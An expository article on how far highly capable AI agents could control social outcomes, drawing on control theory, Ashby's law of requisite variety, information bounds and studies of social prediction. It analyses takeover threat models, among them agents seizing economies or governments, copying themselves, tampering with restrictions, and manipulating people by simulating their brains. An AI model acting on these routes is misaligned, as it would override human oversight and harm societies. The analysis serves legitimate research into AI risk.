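# Limits on how far advanced AI agents can control outcomes in human societies

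## What it means for an agent to control outcomes in a society

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how much control a very capable agent could gain over events in a human society. Several well-known arguments about catastrophic risk include a step in which an agent that reasons far better than any person uses that advantage to take control of an economy or a government. Sceptics doubt this step because societies are hard to predict, the effects of a decision can take months or years to appear, and people have plans of their own and some will resist. The evidence comes from control theory (the engineering study of how to keep a system on course), economics, game theory, computer science and, more recently, the record of AI agents at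 work.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and then achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw either, because she could not reliably win again. Control also comes in levels, so a mayor can lose a fight over one street and still get the transport policy she wanted.

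Some theorists think the word "control" does not fit societies at all. Chin and colleagues discuss the work of Watson and Brezovec, who hold that an outsider can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative these critics recommend, watching how the system operates and then shaping its conditions, comes very close to control through incentives and constraints. That seems right, but it leaves open how reliably the shaping works, which is what people actually argue about.

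### The loop from observation to response

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, treats control as a cycle. Chin and colleagues reduce its many versions to a repeating sequence of sensing, decision-making and intervention. For an agent in a society, it helps to divide the cycle into smaller steps, because different obstacles arise at different points. Suppose a city asks an agent to raise bus ridership by 30% in two years.

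1. The agent observes. It has ticket sales and vehicle positions, a travel survey that is three years old, and no record of the people who gave up waiting and walked.
2. It predicts what residents would do if fares fell or buses ran more often.
3. It plans: cheaper evening fares first, then a bus lane on the busiest road.
4. It acts, which here means that it drafts a proposal. The council votes, managers rewrite the rosters and drivers drive.
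5. Others respond. Some commuters try the bus, shopkeepers on the busy road object to losing their parking, and a taxi firm cuts its prices.
6. The agent observes again, some months later, and tries to work out which of these changes moved the ridership figure.

Returning to observation after each action allows feedback control, in which the agent acts, observes the result and corrects its plan instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. Feedback is the main reason an agent does not need to foresee everything. If the evening fares have no effect, the agent can drop them and try something else. But each cycle takes time, and at four months per cycle, the agent can complete six before the city's deadline.

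### Capability, power and optimisation power

Capability is how well a system performs tasks that someone has given it the means to attempt. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on resources, access, authority and other people's cooperation as well as on skill. The bus agent might be capable enough to write an excellent timetable but have very little power because it has no authority to move any buses.

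Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build much of their case on the distinction between capability and power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. They divide the usual worry about AI into two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to humans losing control. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, and so try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that power. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes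 "a long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society.

Optimisation power is how far an agent can push outcomes towards those it prefers, compared with what would happen without it. Suppose an agent aims to raise a city's bus trips from 100,000 a day to 130,000. If it reaches the target, but new housing along the routes would have brought trips to 110,000 anyway, the agent has added 20,000 trips. If cheap petrol would have cut trips to 95,000 and the agent gets them to 120,000, it has added 25,000, a larger effect even though it missed the target. Success at a goal is therefore a poor measure of an agent's influence without a decent estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and in social affairs that estimate is often the hardest part to get.

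"Intelligence" is the most troublesome of these terms. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Sotala adopts their definition as a starting point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* But this makes greater intelligence bring greater control more or less by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that Stalin would then count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate.

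Sotala's working version avoids some of the circularity by defining intelligence as how well a system can use small amounts of data to learn which actions would best further its goals. Intelligence in this sense is skill at the predicting and planning steps of the loop, which leaves open whether it helps much at the other steps.

### What idealised models assume

Much of the theory of agents comes from models far simpler than a city. The standard one is the Markov decision process, the framework behind most reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state and action. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, lists the key assumptions: the agent sees the complete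 current state, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the rules never change.

An environment of this kind responds to the agent's actions, but it cannot change how it responds. In the city, by contrast, a taxi firm that ignored the first fare cut may match the second because its owner has worked out what the agent is doing. Residents also remember last winter's strike, so their responses can depend on past events. A modeller can account for these memories by including them in the state, but then the agent no longer sees the whole state, which violates another assumption.

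A further assumption is that thinking takes no time or computing resources. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, an imaginary video-game player who can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler worlds count for more. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so no computer could run it, however large.

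Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy must be smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this idea by treating the environment as one large computation that also simulates the agent. More computing power gives Emmy a bigger model, but never one as detailed as the world that contains her. How much this limits her depends on her goal. Chin and colleagues, drawing on the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, require only that a controller's model capture the features necessary for control. A thermostat can keep a room warm by tracking its temperature, without modeling the weather, but nobody has a comparable list of features for controlling a city's travel habits.

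The buttons on Alexei's controller have fixed effects, but an agent in a society mostly acts by getting other people to act. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company, which sets routes, rules and bonuses so that drivers with goals of their own will tend to deliver parcels on time, though this isn't guaranteed. The bus agent's plan likewise passes through the council, the managers and the drivers before it reaches a passenger, and any of them may change it.

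Finally, the standard models have no delay. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the environment usually pauses while the agent chooses an action. They tested a leading learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on simulated control tasks of this turn-based kind and on real-time versions, in which the environment keeps changing during the one time step the agent has to decide. The algorithm did worse on the real-time versions. They then designed an algorithm for the real-time setting, and it outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both settings. The delay in these experiments was a single simulator step, whereas in the city, months pass between a decision and a usable ridership figure. Faster thinking shortens only the part of that wait that the agent spends thinking.

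### Why simple models leave the dispute open

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) explains why it is harder than it sounds to build a model, put a very strong agent in it and see whether the agent gets its way. The paper illustrates its method with an analogy. Suppose Bob claims that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model that tests his claim must include a moving Moon, however crude or detailed the rest of it is.

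Kovarik and colleagues apply the test to an argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no side on whether that is true. One premise of the argument is that restrictions on a powerful agent fail, for instance because the agent can "micro-manage" humans into producing precisely specified outcomes. A sceptic about social control denies that an agent could do this. Kovarik and colleagues say that a model must have at least one of four features to examine the ways round a restriction: other agents or strong optimising processes that react flexibly; the possibility that the agent copies itself; constraints that exist inside the environment, where the agent can tamper with them; or workings that the agent's designer did not know about. The first feature is the one that matters for the claim about micro-managing humans. The life-simulation game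 *The Sims* lacks it because its characters are too inflexible, while *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, has it when smart humans play.

A rigorous result also requires a model in which a team of outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. This is possible for toy problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world or any of the richer environments that Kovarik and colleagues use to illustrate their conditions. Each feature that makes a model relevant also makes it harder to solve, so a model with all the needed features may be too complex for anyone to solve.

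Kovarik and colleagues study extinction under unlimited optimisation, a more extreme outcome than a change in bus ridership. Their conditions do not carry over one by one, but their reasoning does. If an agent dominates a model with passive inhabitants, that does not show it could steer people who resist. A proof that some simple agent fails in some simple world is also weak evidence about an agent that can recruit allies or change the rules. Kovarik and colleagues suggest breaking the problem into separate parts that manageable models can handle. Observation, prediction and cooperation can each be modelled separately, as long as researchers do not treat a result about one part as a conclusion about the whole.

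### The dispute

Some people expect a smarter agent to reach its goal reliably even if nobody can predict its moves, just as a novice can expect the chess program Stockfish to win without knowing what it will play. They, like Sotala, can accept that prediction has limits, but Sotala points out that the existence of limits doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them. A reader who replied to Patel's essay adds that thousands of near-identical copies of one model could pursue a shared goal, with a physicist's grasp of theory and a politician's understanding of people.

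Others expect the returns to intelligence (how much more an agent achieves when its intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed) to diminish quickly in social affairs. In Sotala's summary of the argument, an unpredictable environment forces an agent to use exponentially more resources to weigh possibilities, so extra intelligence helps little past some point. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument about long-range planning. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, arguing that humans are already close to the "irreducible error" caused by chance in the events themselves.

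### Three kinds of limit

The two camps often talk past each other because "AI can't do that" has at least three meanings.

Saying that an agent can't control an outcome can mean that no agent could. One such limit is that any agent inside the world is smaller than the world. Greater intelligence may bring an agent closer to this limit, but many agents, including humans, may be so far from it that it hardly matters in practice.

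The claim that AI agents can't control an outcome can also mean only that present systems can't. For example, Soft Actor-Critic had trouble when its environment kept changing while it chose an action, but this was a problem with one algorithm, and Ramstedt and Pal fixed much of it in the same paper that reported it. Failures of current AI agents are evidence about future agents only if there is reason to think the cause will persist.

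A limit can also apply to everyone involved, including the agent's human opponents. If the city council meets once a month, an agent that wants a bus lane has to wait for the meeting, and so do the shopkeepers who want to stop it. This limit is only a rule, which the council could change at any time, but it slows everyone while it lasts. A shared limit reduces the agent's control over the city without necessarily giving its opponents an advantage. If neither side can predict next year's election well, an agent whose forecasts are poor but slightly better than its rivals' may still beat them. A limit on the agent alone can give people an advantage over it. If the law lets only a human officer sign the city's contracts, she can refuse, and the agent has to persuade her.

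## How control over outcomes is measured and bounded

The number of extra bus trips is a reasonable measure of what a bus agent has achieved, but it can't be used to compare that agent with one that wins lawsuits. As a common unit, theorists use the bit, from information theory, the mathematics of communication. One bit is the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. They use bits to measure how unlikely an agent's achievement was, and bits also appear in two mathematical results about how much any agent can achieve with its observations and actions.

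### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure based on the share of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share, so each extra bit halves the share. If the agent gets the 1,000th best of 1,000,000 equally weighted outcomes, the share is 1/1,000 and its optimisation power is about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024.

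To use the formula, someone must first decide what counts as one outcome and how much weight each outcome gets. That decision can affect the score more than anything the agent does. Suppose a city has 200,000 residents who each take at most one bus trip a day, and an agent raises the daily total to 130,000. If every total from 0 to 200,000 has equal weight, 35% of them are at least that good, and the agent scores 1.5 bits. If instead every possible list of who rode has equal weight, nearly all the lists have totals close to 100,000, and the same total scores about 13,000 bits. If the weights come from a forecast that gave the city a 1% chance of reaching 130,000 without the agent, it scores 6.6 bits.

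Yudkowsky wants the weights to describe what would happen without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, likewise compares the result with a default distribution, the outcomes expected if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The score is therefore only as accurate as the forecast of what would have happened anyway, as with the extra bus trips. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

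The measure also doesn't account for the resources an agent uses. An agent that reaches 130,000 trips by making travel free gets the same score as one that only rearranged the timetable. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He would then have far more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than raw bits in one domain. His definition takes into account the resources an agent uses and requires it to succeed at many kinds of task.

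Bits also don't measure how much an agent changes the world while pursuing its goal. Another commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. The AI can score barely 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power its search for any sign that the coin survived.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Yudkowsky's measure describes what an agent has done, but the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had already worked out a limit on what an agent can achieve. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game played on a table of outcomes, with a row for each disturbance from the world and a column for each response the agent can make. The agent, which Ashby calls the regulator, sees which disturbance has occurred and picks a response. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet.

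If an agent has four possible responses to eight possible disturbances, and different disturbances always give different outcomes under the same response, then the agent can secure any particular outcome against at most four of the disturbances. This is because each response produces that outcome for at most one disturbance. If all eight disturbances are equally likely, no outcome can have a probability above one half, and at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome remains.

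Ashby called the general result the law of requisite variety. With variety measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Here the minimum is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It follows from how a table can be filled in, so no new invention will overturn it. The condition about fixed responses, however, is a claim about the world, and it often fails. If a bus timetable has five spare minutes at the end of each route, a two-minute delay and a four-minute delay both end with the next bus leaving on time, and nobody has to respond to either. Ashby covers such cases by letting each outcome appear k times in a column, which lowers the minimum by log2 k bits. With k = 2, the minimum in the example falls to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica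 website, treats this absorption as "buffering" and subtracts it in the same way.

A minimum of zero does not guarantee success. An agent may have enough responses and still lack the right ones.

### What an observation is worth

Ashby's agent sees every disturbance perfectly. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much an agent gains from observing at all. They compared closed-loop control, which is feedback control, with open-loop control, in which the agent acts without looking. Their bound is:

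ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

- H is entropy, the uncertainty about the system's state. If there are N equally likely states, the entropy is log2 N bits.
- ΔH_closed is the fall in entropy when the agent observes the system and then acts.
- ΔH_open is the largest fall that the agent could achieve by acting without looking.
- I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state, X, and the controller's state, C, which determines its action. It measures how much the agent has learned about the system by the time it acts.

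In the simplest case, an agent can flip a switch or leave it alone, and the switch is equally likely to start on or off. If the agent doesn't look first, the switch remains equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does. If it looks, it can make sure the switch ends up off, so 1 bit of information removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, extend the example to a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the agent learns 0.53 bits and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

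A strong enough action can make observation unnecessary. An agent with a button that turns a switch off whatever its position doesn't need to check the position first. Similarly, a city can keep drivers off a road by closing it, without knowing who was planning to use it.

The LessWrong post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) concludes that a single observed bit can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimisation, which at first seems to conflict with the bound. Suppose that 100 lights are each randomly on or off, and that one of two buttons turns them all off while the other does nothing. An agent that guesses picks the working button half the time. An agent that knows which button works succeeds every time, so this one bit of knowledge removes an extra 50 bits of uncertainty on average.

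The example is consistent with the bound because Touchette and Lloyd, in their longer paper, define ΔH_open as the best result the agent can get without looking, from any starting position. One such position is where the working button is already certain, and from there the agent removes all 100 bits. In practice, then, a one-bit fact can let an agent remove much more than one bit of uncertainty if the agent has a powerful action that depends on that fact. In a city, the fact might be which of two undecided councillors has the casting vote.

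Repeated observations help an agent only to the extent that they contain new information. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that correlated successive measurements reduce entropy by no more than the same number of independent ones would. The bus agent has time for six cycles before its deadline, but if each ridership survey mostly repeats the one before, the agent will learn much less than it would from six independent surveys. It also has to keep surveying, because the city keeps changing. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the information a controller needs to the rate at which the system generates uncertainty on its own. In chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly, an agent may need a steady supply of measurements just to keep things as they are.

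These measures concern uncertainty, and an outcome can be predictable without being successful. When a bus company goes bankrupt and stops running, for example, its ridership is predictably zero. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but it is not sufficient.

### Where greater intelligence helps

Neither bound depends on the agent's intelligence. Ashby argued that an agent with a fixed capacity to receive and respond to information has an absolute limit on its control, however it rearranges its internal workings. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send him 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' manoeuvres have a variety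 of ten million. Even a superintelligent general with these signallers could not answer every manoeuvre.

Lacking the means to act limits an agent just as seriously. The bus agent can't put even a perfect timetable into effect on its own if it has no authority to move buses.

Even within these bounds, a more intelligent agent can have much more control than a less intelligent one. Ashby compares his law with the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who showed that there is a maximum amount of information anyone can extract from a set of data. A bad statistician can extract far less. If a city's planners use a tenth of the information they could get from their ticket data, a smarter agent could do much better than them before reaching any limit of this kind.

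A smarter agent may also notice that it has fewer disturbances to handle than it first appeared. Suppose the eight disturbances in Ashby's game are the combinations of rain or no rain, heavy or light traffic, and school term or holiday. If traffic is heavy exactly when it rains, only four combinations occur, and four responses may be enough. Ashby calls a regularity like this a constraint. He writes that when an agent can't increase its capacity, discovering a constraint is its "only hope". Intelligence would probably help most with tasks like finding hidden regularities in data.

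An agent can also get around this limit by adding capacity. It can ask for better data, hire staff or, if it is software, run more copies of itself. This possibility weakens Ashby's most provocative application of his law, an estimate that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He admitted that the claim was still to be tested and said that its main virtue was being exact. The estimate is plausible for how many details one man could personally correct, but as a measure of what a dictator can bring about, it leaves out the police and officials who acted on his orders. Thousands of AI copies would have far more capacity than one mind, although they would still need something to observe and some means of acting on it.

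### Coarse goals and detailed goals

How much the bounds restrict an agent depends on what it wants. Suppose each of the city's 200,000 residents independently has a 50% chance of taking the bus on a given day. An agent that wanted to fix exactly who rides would have to remove 200,000 bits of uncertainty, but one that cared only about total ridership would face about 10 bits, because the total will almost always fall within 1,000 of 100,000. If a fare cut raises everyone's chance of riding to 65%, the expected total rises to 130,000, and the agent doesn't need to know which residents changed their minds.

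In Ashby's terms, a coarse goal removes the condition that made regulation hard. Many different disturbances now lead to the same total under the same response, so the columns of the table contain many repeats and the minimum drops. Yudkowsky makes a related point about physics. By the second law of thermodynamics, an agent that forces one switch into the right position has to push some disorder elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. This is fine as long as nobody cares about the photon, but an agent that cared about every detail of the universe could not optimise anything.

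Engineers also rely on being able to control one quantity in a system without controlling every part of it. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies information theory to reducing drag in a turbulent flow by acting at the wall. The flow is chaotic and has an enormous number of moving parts, but the only target is drag.

This weakens one sceptical argument about AI. The bounds would be a formidable obstacle for any agent that had to control a society by dictating exactly how its people behave. But an agent that wants a majority in parliament or a larger market share has much less to control, and human politicians and companies achieve such things without directing each individual.

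Coarse goals can still be hard to achieve. The winner of a two-candidate election is a single bit, but in a close race it can depend on whether a few hundred people vote. The bus calculation also assumed that residents decide independently. A strike can keep nearly all of them off the buses at once, changing the total far more than the calculation suggests. The agent could easily observe the strike, but offsetting it would take something much stronger than a fare cut. Coarse control is easy when the agent has a way to move the total, but in most societies others already control the most powerful ways to do that.

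### When people run short of responses

The same bounds apply to the people who supervise or oppose an agent, and Chin and colleagues mainly use them to analyze these people. They add requisite variety and parts whose goals are aligned with those of the whole to goal-setting and the control loop as requirements for being in control. They apply these requirements to individuals, to coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and to humanity as a whole.

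A system's effective variety, meaning what it will actually do, can be smaller than its intrinsic variety, meaning what it could do. For example, a powerful heater may not keep a house warm in a blizzard if its settings never allow full power. Timing also matters, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater is.

A control loop can break at any stage, and Chin and colleagues give examples of AI contributing to each kind of failure. Curated online content can distort what people know about the world, long reliance on AI can weaken their judgement, and an AI agent can take actions that nobody wanted. People can also lack the variety of responses they need. They may have fewer responses than before, as when a company cuts staff in the false belief that AI will replace them, or they may face more problems, as when AI-generated fake evidence swamps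 courts and fake submissions swamp research journals. These examples show how people can lose control without any AI gaining it, but they don't establish how common such losses are.

Suppose a court has enough staff to check 50 exhibits a day, and the number arriving each day rises from 40 to 400. The court can use any of Ashby's ways of coping with a very large system. It can check each exhibit less carefully, hire more staff, or look for a feature the fakes share that lets it reject hundreds of them at once.

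## How far ahead social outcomes can be predicted

An agent can use feedback to correct its mistakes, but it must choose each action before seeing the result, so it needs at least a short forecast. Every forecast has a prediction horizon, the time beyond which it is no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average. For weather, Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the horizon at about ten days. After that, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess based on the local climate. According to *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), weather researchers have concluded that local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data and precision anyone adds.

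Chaos limits prediction because small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost right soon becomes useless. Heninger and Johnson argue that this puts a low ceiling on some skills for any agent, even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the idea with games. Most children learn how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so nobody can beat a careful human. Chess leaves far more room for improvement, and computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997. Pinball is also very hard to play perfectly, but greater intelligence soon stops helping.

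### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks of radius R stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L between them. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball never slows down, and the player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. The ball's path follows from simple geometry, so a failed prediction can't be due to not knowing the rules.

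Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths that are a tiny distance d apart.

1. Because the disk is curved, the balls hit it at slightly different angles. A ball whose path would pass a distance b from the disk's centre hits at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two angles therefore differ by at least d/R.
2. Each bounce turns a ball's path by 2θ, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R.
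3. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disk. By then they are at least 2Ld/R apart.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If they start an atom's width apart, about 10^(−10) m, after 12 bounces they are at least 5^12 times as far apart, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

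By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's starting position more precisely than this would make its velocity less certain, and its path would still become unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. The limit of about 12 bounces therefore applies to any agent.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for how many steps ahead an agent can predict:

steps = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / ln(growth factor)

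For the pinball, with a tolerable error of 2 cm, this is ln(2 × 10^8) / ln 5, or 11.9 bounces. Because the initial error is inside a logarithm, even a large gain in precision adds only a few bounces. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces, however precise the measurements already were.

Predictions can still improve a lot before they reach the limit. A pinball player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict only about three bounces, so a player with atomic precision can predict almost four times as many. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people can if it could design better cameras or build the machine more precisely.

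*Limits of the Technological Singularity* finds the same pattern in a one-line equation, in which each new value is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. If the values are positions in metres, one per second, an initial error of an atom's width spoils the forecast after 49 seconds. Making the measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast only to 74 seconds. In an example with three bodies moving under gravity, improving the precision from 10^(−10) m to 10^(−35) m extends the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394 seconds.

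The paper concludes that machines with vastly more computing power may be only marginally better than humans at predicting and planning. This doesn't follow from these examples, in which the forecaster already has the exact equation and only the precision of the starting measurement changes. Nobody has such an equation for a city, so an agent that found a better model of how residents choose between buses and cars might improve its forecasts greatly, and there is no reason to expect that improvement to follow the same logarithm.

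### From pinball to people

To apply the formula to a society, an agent would need to know how fast errors grow there, and nobody has measured this. The usual argument is that if brains are chaotic, people's behaviour may be unpredictable too.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects laboratory evidence of chaos in the nervous system. Single neurons can fire steadily, periodically or chaotically. When experimenters flash a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, it responds to every flash in the same way. Above that rate it repeats its response only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the response is chaotic. The neurons that handle smell in rabbits normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity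 show chaos or just noise, but recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic.

The limit on predicting the simplified pinball machine follows from geometry and physics, and experiments have found chaos in some neurons. Heninger and Johnson are more cautious about people. They think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but only "plausible" that some human abilities depend on the brain amplifying uncertainty from the scale of atoms. For that to happen, every scale between atoms and behaviour would have to pass the uncertainty upwards. If neurons averaged out the random motion of their molecules, the uncertainty would not reach behaviour.

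AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. That is probably right if complete prediction means forecasting every neuron, but an agent in a society seldom needs to do that. For example, a commuter may catch the 8:10 bus every weekday even if their neurons can't be predicted a second ahead.

Chaos may matter more for manipulation. An agent might simulate someone's brain, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send her the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the real one within about a second. The agent would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to react, as human persuaders do, and its powers of persuasion might be fairly limited. AI Impacts suggested checking this against the most effective brainwashing by humans, but had not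 done so. Rules of thumb work well enough for con artists, who can also watch a victim's reaction and change their story. The argument is therefore stronger against complete control of a person than against persuasion.

AI Impacts offers little evidence about societies and admits to having little expertise on them. Traffic can flow chaotically. Some researchers report chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical, partly because traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. For most social questions, then, chaos is only an analogy, and the better evidence comes from people who have tried to predict social outcomes and measured their accuracy.

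### Three tests of social prediction

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported one such test, the Fragile Families Challenge, in 2020. It used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. The 160 teams of researchers received data on the families up to the child's ninth year and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes a wide range of methods. Some teams built models from theory and earlier research, while others began with a large number of variables. The organisers judged every team's predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept hidden.

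The predictions were scored by R², which is 0 for a forecast no better than guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The teams had almost 13,000 variables, yet a simple model that used only four did nearly as well as the best team's model.

*The InterModel Vigorish* cautions against comparing these scores across outcomes, because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the data the teams used to build their models, 21% of caregivers had lost a job but only 6% of families had been evicted. Someone who knew nothing about the families could predict that none would be evicted and be right 94% of the time.

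Salganik had earlier run a different kind of test with Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. In their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, about 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see what others had downloaded. The experimenters randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

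Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. Almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Social influence also made the hits bigger. The hits grew bigger still, and differed more between worlds, when the website listed the songs in order of popularity.

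In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many users would pass on a Twitter post. They had unusually extensive data on the users, the content and how earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half of the variation in that number.

### Chance, missing data and weak models

A bad forecast can have several causes. Suppose the bus agent expects 130,000 trips a day and the city gets 115,000. The agent may have had the right data but misjudged how people respond to fares, which is a weakness in its model. It may have lacked data on the people who gave up waiting and walked. Or a lorry may have hit a bridge and closed the busiest route, which nobody could have foreseen when the agent made its forecast.

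Greater intelligence directly helps only with the weak model. It can help indirectly with missing data, since a clever agent may work out what to ask or infer one fact from another, but the agent still needs access to the people or records that have the answers. Better reasoning does not help the agent foresee the lorry, although a sensible agent would allow for accidents of some kind.

The Music Lab experiment comes closest to isolating chance. The songs were identical in every world and the experimenters assigned visitors at random, so a forecaster could not have predicted which world would favour which song from any information about the songs. The differences came from who happened to arrive early and what they downloaded. This uncertainty was greatest at the start. Once a song had built up a lead, its later success was much easier to predict, and someone able to add a few hundred early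 downloads might have been able to bring about that success without predicting it.

The causes of unpredictability are harder to separate in the Fragile Families Challenge. The teams used very different methods and none did much better than a simple model, which suggests that cleverer analysis of the same data would not have helped much. The information they needed was either missing from the data or impossible to know in advance. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) looks for the reasons in interviews with 40 carefully selected families from a decades-long study, since interviews can reveal events and relationships that no survey asked about. The families' stories suggest where unpredictability comes from, but 40 stories can't establish how much of it better data would remove.

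Martin and colleagues simulated how posts spread through sharing, so they knew exactly how the cascades worked. Accurate prediction was possible in principle if all the posts were of equal quality and the forecaster knew everything about the system. Small differences in quality, or slight errors in estimating it, considerably lowered the highest achievable accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit was probably not far from what their models had achieved on Twitter. That conclusion depends on how closely real sharing resembles the simulation, but it is based on an estimate of the limit for any model, not just on the failure of a particular one.

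The outcomes in these experiments were also hard to predict because each was for a single family, song or post, where chance matters most. A forecaster who couldn't say which families would face eviction might still predict the city's eviction rate quite well.

### Human and AI forecasters

Some people are much better than others at forecasting public events, which is evidence about how close humans are to the limit of what can be predicted. Sotala's review of expertise discusses the Good Judgment Project, a tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as North Korea launching a new missile or Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The project scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect, 0.5 is the score for always answering 50%, and 2 is the worst possible. In the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters,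 scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07.

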